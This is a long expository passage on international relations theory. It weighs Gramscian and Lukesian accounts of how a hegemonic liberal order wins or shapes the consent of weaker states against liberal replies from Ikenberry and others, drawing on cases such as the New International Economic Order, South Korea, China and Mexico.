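Co-optation is easy to allege because people who already agreed with an institution when they joined it can end up saying the same things as people whom it changed. Manmohan Singh, for example, worked for the UN's trade and development body in the 1960s, and from 1987 to 1990 he ran the staff of the South Commission, which prepared a common programme for developing countries. As India's finance minister in 1991, he borrowed from the IMF, cut tariffs and abolished most industrial licences. He may have been carrying out a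 view he had held for decades, since he had criticised India's inward-looking trade policy in a book published in 1964. Someone who knew only his later career would conclude that a critic had been co-opted.

Cox's example of an absorbed idea is "self-reliance", which began as a call for poor countries to develop independently of the world economy. International agencies then adopted the word for small welfare programmes that helped rural people support themselves, which also kept them from moving to crowded cities. Used in this way, the idea helped to stabilise the world economy it had originally challenged.

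### The New International Economic Order

The largest organised challenge to the liberal order's economic rules came in the 1970s. Oil exporters had roughly quadrupled the price of oil within a few months, and other producers of raw materials hoped to raise their prices too. In May 1974 the UN General Assembly, where developing countries had a large majority, called for a New International Economic Order. These countries wanted higher and steadier prices for their exports, better access to rich countries' markets, more say at the IMF and the right to control or nationalise foreign companies. Cox saw their joint campaign as a possible forerunner of counter-hegemony, his term for an organised opposition with its own plan for how society should run.

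Rich countries accepted several of the demands in a reduced form. For example, the developing countries wanted a Common Fund of about $6 billion to pay for stocks of commodities such as copper and cocoa. Managers would buy when prices were low and sell when they were high. Governments agreed in 1980 on a fund of about $750 million, but the United States never ratified the agreement. It came into force in 1989, by which time the tin scheme had collapsed and the coffee scheme was about to lose its export quotas. The fund has since mostly financed small development projects.

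Rich countries charged lower tariffs on many goods from developing countries than on the same goods from elsewhere, and GATT members made this permanently lawful in 1979. The lower tariffs helped some exporters, but each rich country chose which goods and which countries would benefit. The United States excluded most textiles and shoes, which poor countries were best placed to sell, and at first it also excluded most of the oil exporters. It could also withdraw the lower tariffs, so recipients had a new benefit to lose.

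Meanwhile the World Bank and several rich governments gave more attention to "basic needs" such as food, clean water and primary schooling. Many poor people badly needed these things, but some developing-country governments suspected that the new emphasis shifted discussion from inequality between countries to their failings at home.

This much looks like *trasformismo* on a world scale, but the end of the campaign looks more like coercion, or at least like bad luck while facing a stronger party. At a summit in Cancún in October 1981, President Reagan refused to let the General Assembly take over questions that belonged to the IMF, the World Bank and GATT. American interest rates had risen to nearly 20 per cent as the Federal Reserve fought inflation, and many developing countries had borrowed heavily in dollars at floating rates. In August 1982, Mexico announced that it could not pay its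 debts. Over the next few years, dozens of governments that had asked for more say at the IMF sought loans from it.

They had also been less united than they sounded in their speeches. The price rise had badly hurt poor countries without oil, while the oil exporters put much of their new wealth in American and European banks. The exporters' leaders already had good reasons to keep the financial system sound, so nobody had to absorb them.

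### Putting policy out of the voters' reach

Stephen Gill, a political scientist at York University in Toronto, where Cox also taught, extended the argument in the 1990s. He gave the name "new constitutionalism" to the use of treaties and independent agencies to keep economic policy away from elected majorities. In his view, the purpose was to make governments answer more to investors and less to voters.

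The European Central Bank shows how governments can delegate a task to experts in a way that is very hard to reverse. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made stable prices the bank's main goal and forbade governments to give it instructions. Changing that goal requires a treaty amendment that every member of the European Union must ratify. By contrast, when Britain's new Labour government let the Bank of England set interest rates in 1997, any later parliament could take back that power by a simple majority.

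NAFTA let foreign investors take a government to arbitration. Metalclad, an American company, had bought a waste site in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, and the local council refused it a permit to open a landfill there. In 2000 a tribunal ordered Mexico to pay the company nearly $17 million, which a Canadian court later reduced slightly. The same rules covered all three countries, but investors won several cases against Mexico and Canada and none against the United States.

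Ikenberry had in mind a constitution that reassures weaker states, but Gill describes one that reassures owners of capital by stopping voters from taxing or regulating them heavily. A Mexican shareholder may gain from such rules while an American factory worker may lose. The binding institution then benefits a class as well as a state, so counting only what the United States gained or lost would miss much of the effect.

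Ordinary voters may also want such limits. High inflation hurts people with small savings and fixed pensions, and a majority can sensibly decide not to trust the next government with control of the money supply. Gill's case is strongest where a later majority has changed its mind but cannot act on it. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for a rescue. Greece's banks were closed at the time, and the European Central Bank had capped their emergency credit. Eight days later the government accepted terms that were at least as strict.

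Larger states have had more freedom to break fiscal rules. In November 2003, France and Germany were both breaking the European Union's limit on budget deficits, and EU finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them. A rule that protects investors everywhere can still bind smaller states more tightly than larger ones.

The United States has also undone some such protections. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 ended investor arbitration between the United States and Canada and narrowed it for Mexico. The Trump administration wanted this change partly because it thought the old rules encouraged companies to move jobs abroad. American business groups objected to it. If the American government had simply been the agent of its investors, it would have kept the old rules.

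### Did Cox stretch Gramsci too far?

In 1998 Randall Germain and Michael Kenny argued that Cox and his followers had taken Gramsci's concepts out of the setting that gave them meaning. For Gramsci, civil society works alongside a particular national state with its own schools, courts and police. There is no world government, so it is unclear what a "global civil society" would support or depend on. Germain and Kenny also thought the *Notebooks* too ambiguous to support international theorists' confident readings of them.

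Cox partly answered this criticism by arguing that Gramsci's concepts are deliberately loose and become precise only when applied to a particular situation. Gramsci was also less national in outlook than the criticism implies. He took the phrase "passive revolution" from Vincenzo Cuoco, who had used it for the changes that Napoleon's armies brought to Italy. Budd (2007), in *Gramsci's Marxism and international relations*, notes that Gramsci occasionally wrote of hegemony between countries, such as France's attempt to lead nineteenth-century Europe.

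But Gramsci's own interests do not remove the difficulty. An Italian peasant met the state and its allies every week, in the schoolroom and at Mass, whereas a Bolivian farmer may live under an IMF programme for years without meeting anyone from the Fund. Most of the people whose consent Cox describes are ministers, officials and economists.

*Common-sense Constructivism and Hegemony in World Politics* (Hopf, 2013) also criticizes this narrowness. Hopf credits Cox with combining material power and ideas, which few other writers on hegemony do, but says Cox reduces Gramsci's common sense to the economic opinions of elites. Hopf studies Russia, where leaders wanted to join the Western economic order but the public's everyday beliefs had little to do with market democracy. If Hopf is right, agreement among finance ministers is poor evidence of hegemony in Gramsci's full sense. It would show an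 alliance of elites, which could break once the public had a chance to object. Inderjeet Parmar's case studies and Steven Lukes's theory of power bear on how elites and the public come to want what they do.

### Ideas, dollars and soldiers

Other Marxists thought Cox had become too interested in ideas. Peter Burnham argued in 1991 that Cox gave ideas, institutions and material power equal weight, and so overlooked how the need for profit limits every government. Burnham had studied Britain's recovery after 1945. Britain made the pound convertible on 15 July 1947, as its American loan required. Holders of pounds rushed to exchange them for dollars, and Britain suspended convertibility five weeks later. The United States accepted the suspension and soon gave Britain more money under the Marshall Plan.

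A follower of Cox could call this a concession that won British consent. A reading closer to Burnham's would give consent little weight. Britain had run short of dollars and American exporters needed customers who could pay, so pressing for the original terms would have ruined a trading partner for no benefit.

Budd makes a similar complaint about security. He argues that European governments followed Washington mostly because American nuclear weapons protected them from the Soviet Union. He adds that rapid growth limited quarrels among the allies, and he attributes that growth to the huge military spending of the period. The point about protection is strong, and the Cold War creates the same problem for Ikenberry's theory. The claim about growth is weaker, because Japan grew faster than any other large economy while spending only about 1 per cent of its output on defence. Supporters of the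 claim reply that Japan sold its goods into a world market that American arms spending had enlarged.

These critics have a better case against Cox than against Gramsci. Cox held that an order is less hegemonic the more it has to use force. Budd replies that a vast military confrontation was the central fact of the decades Cox called consensual. Gramsci never treated consent and material interest as opposites in this way, since a pay rise or a dollar loan is both a material benefit and a reason to accept whoever grants it. Cox did allow that consent was weaker in poor countries. It was very weak in Iran and Guatemala, whose governments the United States helped to overthrow in 1953 and 1954.

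### Can the theory be wrong?

Rich countries granted some demands of the New International Economic Order in a weaker form, and a Gramscian can call that *trasformismo*. If they had refused every demand, a Gramscian could have said that they were defending their domination. Neither response is evidence for the theory if it can explain both.

A very large concession ought to be different. During the 1970s Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and other exporters took over most of the foreign oil companies' operations on their territory, which moved a valuable part of the world economy from Western companies to governments outside the West. They have kept control of their oil ever since. Yet Cox wrote that a rebuilt liberal hegemony could accommodate the nationalisation of industries. A theorist can then say that the essential is something more basic, such as the use of dollars to pay for oil, and can keep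 redefining it in this way.

Gramsci attacked this habit in other Marxists. He complained that they responded to every political movement by asking who profited, and always answered that some part of the ruling class did. Since a ruling group usually finds a way to benefit in the end, this answer could never be wrong. He remarked that "this sort of infallibility, therefore, comes very cheap". He wanted them to study what a movement's followers needed and which of its demands won general support, and to consider only at the end whether its leaders would betray it.

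His followers can fairly point out that the theory does rule some things out. Cox said that hegemony was absent for seventy years after 1875, so he did not find it everywhere. Gramsci's claim that concessions stop short of the essential could be proved wrong if theorists said beforehand what the essential is, but few have. Cox might also have objected to the demand for predictions, because he wanted to understand particular historical periods rather than discover general laws. That is a reasonable aim for a historian, but it leaves the theory unable to settle the argument with Ikenberry. Distinguishing self-restraint from entrenchment requires tests that could prove either side wrong.

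### The old order's crisis

In 1930 Gramsci described a crisis in which "the old is dying and the new cannot be born", and called this period an interregnum. Liberal governments across Europe had lost the trust of their peoples, and fascists were gaining from it. Since the financial crisis of 2008, Gramscian scholars have applied the passage to the liberal order. Rune Møller Stahl used it in a 2019 article on how governments rule when no set of ideas has wide consent. Andreas Bieler and Adam David Morton described an organic crisis of global capitalism in 2018.

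Gramsci distinguished organic crises, which threaten the foundations of an order, from ordinary political troubles that can pass, such as a bank failure or a lost election. In an organic crisis, people abandon the parties and leaders who used to represent them, and those leaders have nothing convincing left to offer. Writers in this tradition therefore treat Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election, both in 2016, as symptoms of an organic crisis that had been building for years.

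Cox's argument that hegemony abroad grows out of a class's leadership at home helps explain why the United States has done so much to disable rules it led in writing, a fact that troubles both the realists and Ikenberry. Realists attribute this to relative decline, but the angriest opponents of the trade rules have been American voters, not Chinese diplomats. If American workers stop believing that open markets serve them too, a candidate can win the presidency by promising to close those markets, even when the rules still favour American companies abroad.

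People who lost work may have voted against the policy they blamed, which would explain much of the same evidence without a theory of hegemony. David Autor and his colleagues found that American districts more exposed to Chinese imports lost more factory jobs, and that such places shifted towards the Republicans in the 2016 presidential election. Gramsci's approach adds something only if many of those who lost work had earlier accepted open trade against their own interests. They may never have accepted it, or it may have served them well enough until Chinese competition arrived.

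The dates also conflict. Cox thought the American hegemonic order was breaking down by about 1970. The WTO, NAFTA, the euro and the enlargement of NATO all came later, and most of the recent writers begin the crisis in 2008. The two accounts are compatible if a new hegemony formed in the 1980s, which Cox had considered possible. But many of the governments that joined in those years had just been through a debt crisis, so it is hard to say how much of their agreement was consent.

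## Can an order shape what its weaker members want?

A finance minister who opens his country's markets during a debt crisis may believe that open markets will make the country richer, or he may just need the loan. If he believes it, he has consented in the ordinary sense, but a critic can still ask how he came to believe it. If he learned it at an American university and heard it again from every official he met in Washington, the order may have produced the consent that its defenders cite in its favour.

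The political theorist Steven Lukes called this kind of influence the third dimension of power. He developed the idea from a debate about who ran American cities.

### From New Haven to the third dimension

Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). He recorded who got their way in disputed decisions, such as which neighbourhoods to rebuild. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. On Dahl's view, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view of power.

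Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision, which is the second dimension of power. A tenant farmer who expects eviction if he complains about the rent will say nothing at the village meeting. Dahl's method would record no dispute and no loser, although anyone who asked the farmer in private would learn of his grievance.

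Lukes's *Power* (1974, later enlarged) added that the powerful may prevent the grievance from forming at all. The farmer might think the rent fair because everyone he has ever listened to thinks so. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013) quotes Lukes's suggestion that "the supreme exercise of power" may be to shape other people's wishes so that they comply willingly. To cover all three dimensions of power, Lukes said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He later thought this too narrow because a teacher or parent may use power for the other person's good, so the definition fits domination better than power in general.

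### Gary and East Chicago

Lukes's main example comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, and in the 1940s both had very dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962.

Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had founded Gary in 1906 and was by far its largest employer. East Chicago had several steel companies, none as dominant. U.S. Steel did not campaign against a law in Gary or threaten to leave. Its executives mostly avoided taking a position, and local politicians guessed what the company would dislike and left the subject alone. Using interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, Crenson also found that pollution was less likely to become a public issue where industry had a reputation for power.

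Someone who applied Dahl's method to Gary in 1955 would have found no decision to study. But the case illustrates the second dimension at least as well as the third, and Lukes places it on the border between them. If the people of Gary hated the smoke and kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, nobody had shaped their wants. Lukes argues that people would rather not be poisoned, whether or not they say so, as long as cleaner air doesn't mean losing their jobs. The people of Gary could not be sure that it wouldn't. East Chicago's mills stayed open after 1949, which suggests that the fear was exaggerated, although a city with several employers would also suffer less from losing one.

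East Chicago shows roughly what Gary might have done under a less dominant company. The liberal order has no similar comparison case, because there is no second world economy that the United States did not lead. If an order shapes what its members want, their agreement is weak evidence that its terms are fair, but this does not show that the terms are unfair. The critic has to say what the members would otherwise have wanted and give some evidence for it. In 1974 Lukes proposed looking at what people would choose if they were free of the other party's power and could decide democratically. That standard is reasonable, but such choices are very hard to observe.

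### The liberal version

Liberals have described much the same process. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, argue that hegemons alter what foreign elites believe, as well as the rewards and penalties they face. Through what they call socialisation, leaders of weaker states come to accept the hegemon's ideas about proper conduct as their own. This makes an order easier to run, since leaders who believe in a rule do not need a bribe or a threat each time it applies.

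Socialisation can happen in several ways. Under persuasion, beliefs change first and policies follow. Under inducement, a government first changes its policy to get a loan or avoid a penalty, and its leaders come to believe in the policy later, perhaps because they have had to defend it at home. Under internal reconstruction, the hegemon occupies a country and rewrites its institutions, as the United States did in West Germany and Japan.

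Ikenberry and Kupchan expect socialisation to work mainly after wars and crises, which discredit the old rulers, and they think elites matter more than the public. European crowds cheered Woodrow Wilson in 1918 and 1919, but their governments did not adopt his ideas about peace. After 1945 the United States had far more success with governments that needed its money and troops. The article also finds that Indian elites absorbed British political ideas more deeply than Egyptian elites did.

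Ikenberry and Kupchan also argue that socialisation mostly follows coercion, which is a large concession for a liberal theory. A European minister's sincere agreement in 1960 may have begun as his predecessor's reluctant agreement in 1946, when their country was short of dollars. Ikenberry and Kupchan hold that the later belief is still real and makes the order legitimate. A Gramscian would accept their history but deny that the order is legitimate.

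Inderjeet Parmar takes the Gramscian side. In *The US-led liberal order* (2018), he praises Ikenberry for taking elite socialisation seriously but objects that liberals treat it as benign or politically neutral. He describes it as the incorporation of foreign elites into the hegemon's agenda, with their full cooperation. He combines Gramsci with Karl Kautsky, a German socialist who argued in 1914 that the great powers' ruling classes might jointly exploit the rest of the world instead of fighting each other. The First World War seemed to discredit this idea, but Parmar thinks it fits the period after 1945. He tests his argument on South Korea and China because liberals count both among the order's successes.

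### South Korea, 1945 to 1953

In August 1945 the United States divided Korea, until then a Japanese colony, at the 38th parallel and left the north to Soviet troops. Koreans had already set up People's Committees across the country and declared a provisional government. American commanders refused to accept this government and declared the south "semi-hostile". They governed it under military law, using Japanese colonial statutes and police methods, and backed Syngman Rhee, a fierce anti-communist who had lived abroad for decades.

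The United Nations sent a commission to oversee elections in all of Korea. The Soviet Union would not let it into the north, and the United States pressed it to go ahead in the south alone. Parmar, who used the commission's papers, reports that unions, farmers, women's groups and student bodies opposed a separate election because right-wing violence had made a fair one impossible. Only Rhee's party and the National Police wanted a separate election. The commission observed about 2 per cent of polling stations in 1948 and declared the vote fair. The United States used this finding to win recognition for the new state. By June 1950 political violence in the south had killed about 100,000 people.

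The United States then fought the Korean War under the UN flag, though the UN had little say in how it was fought. American aircraft dropped 635,000 tons of bombs on the north, more than in the whole Pacific theatre of the Second World War, and 32,000 tons of napalm. Parmar cites estimates of 2.5 million to 4 million Korean deaths. After the ceasefire, American aid went mostly to Rhee's army and police. A much smaller amount paid for the education of a moderate elite, whom Parmar calls "friendly critics" of the regime. He thinks they were meant for a time when dictatorship would no longer hold.

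The historian Gregg Brazinsky, whose work Parmar uses and disputes, thinks the United States would have preferred a democracy but put a stable ally first because of the Cold War. Parmar replies that repression and the training of moderates were parts of one policy, in which the police removed radicals and moderates were trained on scholarships to replace them. The effect would have been much the same whether or not anyone in Washington planned it.

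Parmar says little about how the war began. North Korea invaded with Soviet approval on 25 June 1950, which gave many southerners their own reason to want American troops. His evidence is also much stronger on force than on belief. A hegemon that can choose a country's rulers gets a like-minded government without persuading anyone. Rhee had a doctorate from Princeton and had opposed communism long before 1945, so the Americans did not need to change his mind. They helped him into power and let his police deal with those who disagreed.

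Large majorities of South Koreans now support the American alliance in opinion polls. A follower of Lukes has grounds to doubt how independent this opinion is, because it follows seventy years of American protection and schooling within the order. But most South Koreans also know what life is like in the North, so treating their preference as a product of American influence alone would be strange.

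### American foundations in China

China was far too strong for the United States to choose its rulers. In the 1970s, China still presented itself as a revolutionary power and a friend of the countries that demanded a New International Economic Order. It joined the WTO in 2001, and in January 2017 Xi Jinping defended globalisation to business leaders at Davos as Donald Trump, who had promised tariffs, prepared to take office.

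Parmar gives some of the credit to networks of American foundations, universities and scholars. The Ford Foundation paid for the "Ford class", in which economists such as Lawrence Klein and Gregory Chow helped train more than 500 Chinese graduate students in subjects like econometrics and international finance. Other students took doctorates in the United States and returned to China to set up university programmes on markets and prices. The foundation also funded research institutes that advised the Chinese government, including the China Center for Economic Research.

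American donors also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Chinese "civil society". More than 95 per cent of the Ford Foundation's money for this purpose went to organisations licensed by the Chinese state. Critics mocked them as "government-organised non-governmental organisations". In Parmar's reading, the donors wanted to help an overstretched state manage rapid change, not to build an independent opposition. He notes that successive American administrations effectively authorised the work.

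The Chinese leadership had asked for this help. Deng Xiaoping began his economic reforms in 1978, and the first Ford class opened in 1985, so the training cannot explain the decision to reform, though it probably affected how officials carried it out. Parmar himself contrasts China with Chile and Indonesia, weaker states where American-trained economists had more freedom to shape policy. The Communist Party may have used the foundations at least as much as they used it. It adopted the economics but kept its political monopoly, and since 2017 a Chinese law has put foreign organisations like Ford under police supervision.

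Both cases also raise a difficulty for Parmar's use of the third dimension. He says Korean and Chinese rulers shared real interests with American ones and grew rich from them. If so, nobody deceived these rulers about their interests. The people with mistaken wants would have to be the Korean and Chinese public. Parmar shows that many of them got a poor share of the gains, but he offers little evidence about what they believed. He does report that ordinary Koreans in 1948 knew they did not want a separate election.

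### Economists and open capital markets

Case studies cannot show how often training abroad changes policy. In *Neoliberal Economists and Capital Account Liberalization in Emerging Markets*, Chwieroth (2007) looked for a general pattern across about thirty emerging markets over roughly two decades. From the 1970s on, many governments let investors move money across their borders more freely. Chwieroth used the universities where senior economic officials had studied as a sign of their beliefs. He found that governments were more likely to open their capital markets when economists with free-market training held the main economic posts, especially when they formed a coherent team.

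Socialisation would produce this pattern, but so could selection. Suppose that ten of twenty governments have already decided to open their markets. Eight of those ten appoint an American-trained minister to reassure investors, and so do two of the others. Only the ten that had already decided to open their markets do so. Eight of the ten governments with American-trained ministers have then opened their markets, compared with two of the ten without, even though the training didn't affect any government's decision.

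When Carlos Salinas became president of Mexico in 1988, he chose Pedro Aspe, who had a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as finance minister. Salinas had a Harvard doctorate himself and already wanted open markets. Selection may also happen earlier, since a student who distrusts markets is less likely to apply to the University of Chicago. Statistical controls for a country's economy and politics help only if they capture what the president intended. A study of ministers who died in office, or of students who won a place abroad by lottery, would be more convincing.

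Training alone is not enough. Leiteritz, in *Sustaining open capital accounts*, compares Peru and Colombia. Both had elite economists who believed in free markets, both faced pressure from the IMF, and both opened up in the early 1990s. Peru stayed open, while Colombia soon brought back some controls. Leiteritz attributes the difference to relations between the state and business in each country. Not all foreign ideas favour the hegemon's policy, either. Pinheiro, Chwieroth and Hicks found that developing countries with more ties to international non-governmental organisations were less likely to open their capital markets. An IMF programme made opening more likely, as did opening by competitors, and neither requires a change of belief.

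### Do members of the same organisations grow alike?

Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, asked whether states that belong to the same organisations come to want the same things. They compared how similar the interests of pairs of states were over time with how many structured organisations each pair shared. A structured organisation has its own working bodies and procedures, not just occasional meetings.

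Scholars usually measure the similarity of two states' interests by their votes in the UN General Assembly. A common score counts a yes as 1, an abstention as 2 and a no as 3, adds up the differences between the two states, and converts the total to a scale from −1 to 1:

similarity = 1 − 2 × (actual difference ÷ largest possible difference)

The largest possible difference over 50 votes is 100. Two states whose votes differ by a total of 30 would score 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. If they differed by only 10 a few years later, they would score 0.8, and a researcher would say their interests had converged.

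Bearce and Bondanella found strong support for convergence, both worldwide and within regions. Shared membership in unstructured bodies had no such effect, which helps to rule out the simplest alternative, that friendly states join all kinds of organisations together and were growing closer anyway. Bondanella (2009), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence*, found more convergence in organisations whose members had more opportunities to interact. She argued that officials can persuade each other about causes and effects without coming to feel a common identity. A minister might, for example, change their view of inflation without feeling any more American.

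Selection remains a problem, because states may reserve the most structured organisations for partners they already trust. Davis and Pratt (2019) examined the membership of 252 economic organisations from 1948 to 2014 and found that security ties influenced which states joined and which stayed. Alliances may therefore explain both why states belong to the same organisations and why they share interests.

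Bearce and Bondanella's most relevant finding is that the effect weakened as the power gap between the two states grew, which does not support the critics. If the order mainly led weak members to want what the strong one wanted, the United States and Honduras should converge more than Belgium and the Netherlands. The result is closer to the opposite. Bearce and Bondanella connect it to the argument that great powers often use organisations to coerce, which would put unequal pairs in the first or second dimension of power. The score also does not show which of the two states moved.

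General Assembly votes are a doubtful guide to what governments want, as earlier research on American aid to Security Council members would suggest. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2021), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Have a Socialization Effect on Member State Preferences?*, interviewed twelve officials from European missions in New York, who described meetings every morning to agree on a common vote. Governments that vote together after such a meeting may still want different things. A German official recalled that when Cyprus wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia, other members told it that it was blocking consensus.

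The same officials said that nobody coordinates the speeches that each government gives at the opening of the Assembly every September. Chelotti and colleagues therefore compared the words in these speeches with those in the European Union's own, using American speeches as the opposite pole in one test and Russian speeches in another. A country has most to gain from imitating the Union while it is applying to join, so if it were only pretending, it should sound most European as a candidate and drift back after joining. Chelotti and colleagues found that countries moved towards the Union's positions as members and did not drift back. The countries that joined in 2004 also came to speak more about themes associated with the Union's foreign policy.

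This is better evidence than the votes that an institution can change what governments want, or at least what they say when they have less reason to pretend. But the evidence comes from an unusually close organisation with no single hegemon, so it does not show that the IMF or the WTO has a similar effect. New members also still had some reason to pretend, because they had European subsidies to consider. The effect is also an average, with exceptions such as Hungary, which joined in 2004 and under Viktor Orbán repeatedly blocked common European positions on Russia and China.

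### Perhaps the weak see through it

James Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist, thought that scholars who believe the powerful can shape what the powerless want have usually listened to the powerless only when the powerful could hear them too. In the late 1970s he lived in a Malaysian village of about seventy households, where combine harvesters had just taken away much of the poor families' work. The poor were polite to the rich farmers who hired the machines but called them greedy in private, and some worked slowly on purpose or secretly sabotaged the harvesters. Scott described this in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he called what subordinates say out of their rulers' hearing the "hidden transcript".

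Scott distinguished a thick version of false consciousness, in which people believe their subordination is just, from a thin version, in which they only believe it is inevitable. He rejected the thick version and thought the thin one more plausible. People who think resistance is hopeless will comply out of prudence, and an outsider can mistake their compliance for a belief that their subordination is just.

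Diplomats have hidden transcripts too, and some WTO delegates revealed theirs when they told Focus on the Global South that they had kept silent against their better judgement. A government may praise open markets in a letter to the IMF because it needs the next loan instalment, and some of Cox's co-opted elites may only have learned which words to use. If Scott is right, the Gramscian conclusion partly holds, because prudent compliance is no better evidence of fair terms than shaped belief is. But the explanation becomes the realist one, that weak states comply because of power and would stop if that power disappeared.

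Lukes accepts that many subordinates see through their rulers, but replies that this does not show that all do. A person can also resent a landlord and still think land should have landlords. Scott's examples come largely from slavery, serfdom and caste, where masters gave the powerless little reason to believe in the system. A central banker with a good salary, a doctorate from Chicago and friends at the IMF has many more reasons to believe in the international order.

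### Who is to say that they are wrong?

Talk of false consciousness can easily become condescending. A scholar in London or New York who says that Chinese workers have mistaken their own interests is claiming to know their lives better than they do. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people have escaped extreme poverty since 1978, and a worker who left a village for a factory in Shenzhen could have given sensible reasons for the move. Colonial governments relied on the same kind of claim. Parmar reports that American officials thought Koreans too backward to know what was good for them, and a critic of those officials should be slow to say something similar about Chinese workers.

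People may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Prasad and Rajan recall in *A Pragmatic Approach to Capital Account Liberalization* that in the mid-1990s mainstream economists "of nearly all stripes" recommended opening capital markets as a step in economic development. A minister in Bangkok who accepted that advice was following the experts, as he would have done on vaccines. He proved too trusting, since the crisis of 1997 and 1998 overwhelmed even countries that had seemed well managed. Economists still disagree about the benefits of opening. Henry (2007) argues that the textbook case for it holds up well, and that most studies that find no benefit are poor tests of that case.

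How a belief responds to new evidence partly shows whether it came from influence or good reasons. Someone persuaded by evidence should reconsider when the evidence changes, while a belief that rests on loyalty or career will last longer. Brazil taxed foreign purchases of its shares and bonds in 2009, when it feared too much money was coming in, and other emerging economies took similar steps. In 2012 the IMF itself accepted that such controls are sometimes useful. So the belief that countries should remove controls could be corrected, although it took a severe crisis and more than ten years. The order may have mostly shifted the burden of proof, so that a finance minister in 1996 had to justify keeping controls but hardly had to justify removing them.

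### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers have a more exact way to ask whether to take a want at face value. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, not because he had learned anything new about them.

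The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows were very unlikely to have been healthier, since they had a much worse position in Indian society. They had probably come to expect so little that they did not see their condition as something to complain about. Sen's example does not depend on reading the widows' minds, because a doctor can examine their health.

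One way to test for adaptation in Elster's example is to put the grapes back within the fox's reach. If he then eats them, his earlier indifference was adaptive. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader cautions that many people who seem to have adapted have only made the best of bad options. For example, a woman who eats last so that her husband will not beat her has not come to prefer hunger. In the terms of Gruber's example, a state that takes 6 because the alternative is 4 may still want 10.

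India's acceptance of the WTO's rules on drug patents looks like that sort of bargain. In 2020, twenty-six years after signing the rules, the Indian government was still trying to loosen them.

The Philippines is a harder case for the idea that an order shapes what its weaker members want. The United States ruled it for almost half a century, set up its schools, trained many of its leaders, and kept large military bases there after independence in 1946. In September 1991, when the agreement on the bases was expiring, the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against a new treaty that President Corazon Aquino had campaigned for, and the American forces left the following year. Politicians who had grown up within the order had refused one of its central institutions when they had a real choice. In 2014, after China had taken control of a shoal that the Philippines claims, another government invited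 American forces back to Philippine bases, a change that fear of China explains better than schooling does.

Often, though, leaving an order does not restore the position a country had before it joined. Andrés Manuel López Obrador had criticised NAFTA for years, and in 2017 the Trump administration threatened to end it. When López Obrador won the Mexican presidency the next year, his team backed the negotiations to replace it with a similar agreement. He may have come to see merits in free trade, or Mexicans may have learned to want what they had. But by then, factories built in northern Mexico over a quarter-century depended on the American market, so even a president who still wished Mexico had never signed would have had good reason to stay.

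## How can self-restraint be told from entrenchment?

Mexico stayed in a trade agreement that its new president had criticised for years. Ikenberry could have taken this as a sign that Mexico was satisfied with the agreement, and Gruber as a sign that it was trapped. Members' behaviour will rarely show which reading is right, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

Ikenberry summarises the most hostile version of the charge that American institutions disguise an empire. It comes from the political scientist Chalmers Johnson, who thought the American "empire" was as coercive and exploitative as the Soviet one and expected its resentful junior partners to bring it down. In *Why American Power Endures* (2022), Ikenberry still called it a mistake to see the American order as just another empire.

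### The liberal reply

Ikenberry doesn't deny that the leader gains. In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), a talk about his book of the same name, he compared the leader's rules to an investment.

He replies that the other members also get things an empire would not give them. In *Crisis of the Old Order*, the book's opening chapter, he writes that the postwar rules "muted and mediated" American advantages. Weaker states had a voice in Washington and grew richer. South Korea built its economy on exports and became a democracy in the late 1980s. He also credits the order with helping to bring half a billion people out of poverty. In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, Ikenberry (2018) grants that the order is hierarchical but denies that it is imperial, because no single state rules it and newcomers can rise within it, as Germany and Japan did.

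The best part of the reply is that general rules give others grounds for complaint. Many governments will accept a rule only if it is written in general terms, and anyone can then cite it, even against the states that wrote it. An empire's clients have no such rule to cite if the empire gives each of them separate orders. Ikenberry gives the example of sovereignty norms, which European states developed for their own use and independence movements in Asia and Africa turned against the European empires in the twentieth century. The WTO ruling on American steel tariffs is a smaller example.

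Ikenberry also separates support for open rules from support for American leadership. Many governments want the rules but have doubts about American leadership. If the rules were only a cover for American power, these governments would have little reason to maintain them as that power declined.

### Moyn's answer

In *Soft Sells*, a review of *Liberal Leviathan* in The Nation, the historian Samuel Moyn argues that Ikenberry never finds a clear line between empire and hegemony. A 1953 article by John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson described Britain's "informal empire", which worked through free trade where it could and used force or direct rule where it had to. Later historians described British rule through local elites. Ikenberry's hegemon does much the same, and Moyn adds that it can always leave the negotiating table and "scramble the fighter jets".

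Moyn also quotes Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain and defended British rule around 1900 by saying that it improved the lives of its subjects. Moyn argues that softer domination is still domination, and that its beneficiaries have always described it in moral terms. He compares Ikenberry's claim that American hegemony had "liberal characteristics" to saying that a poor man in a clean shirt has wealthy characteristics. He thinks liberalism and hegemony conflict, since an order can treat its members more equally only by becoming less hegemonic.

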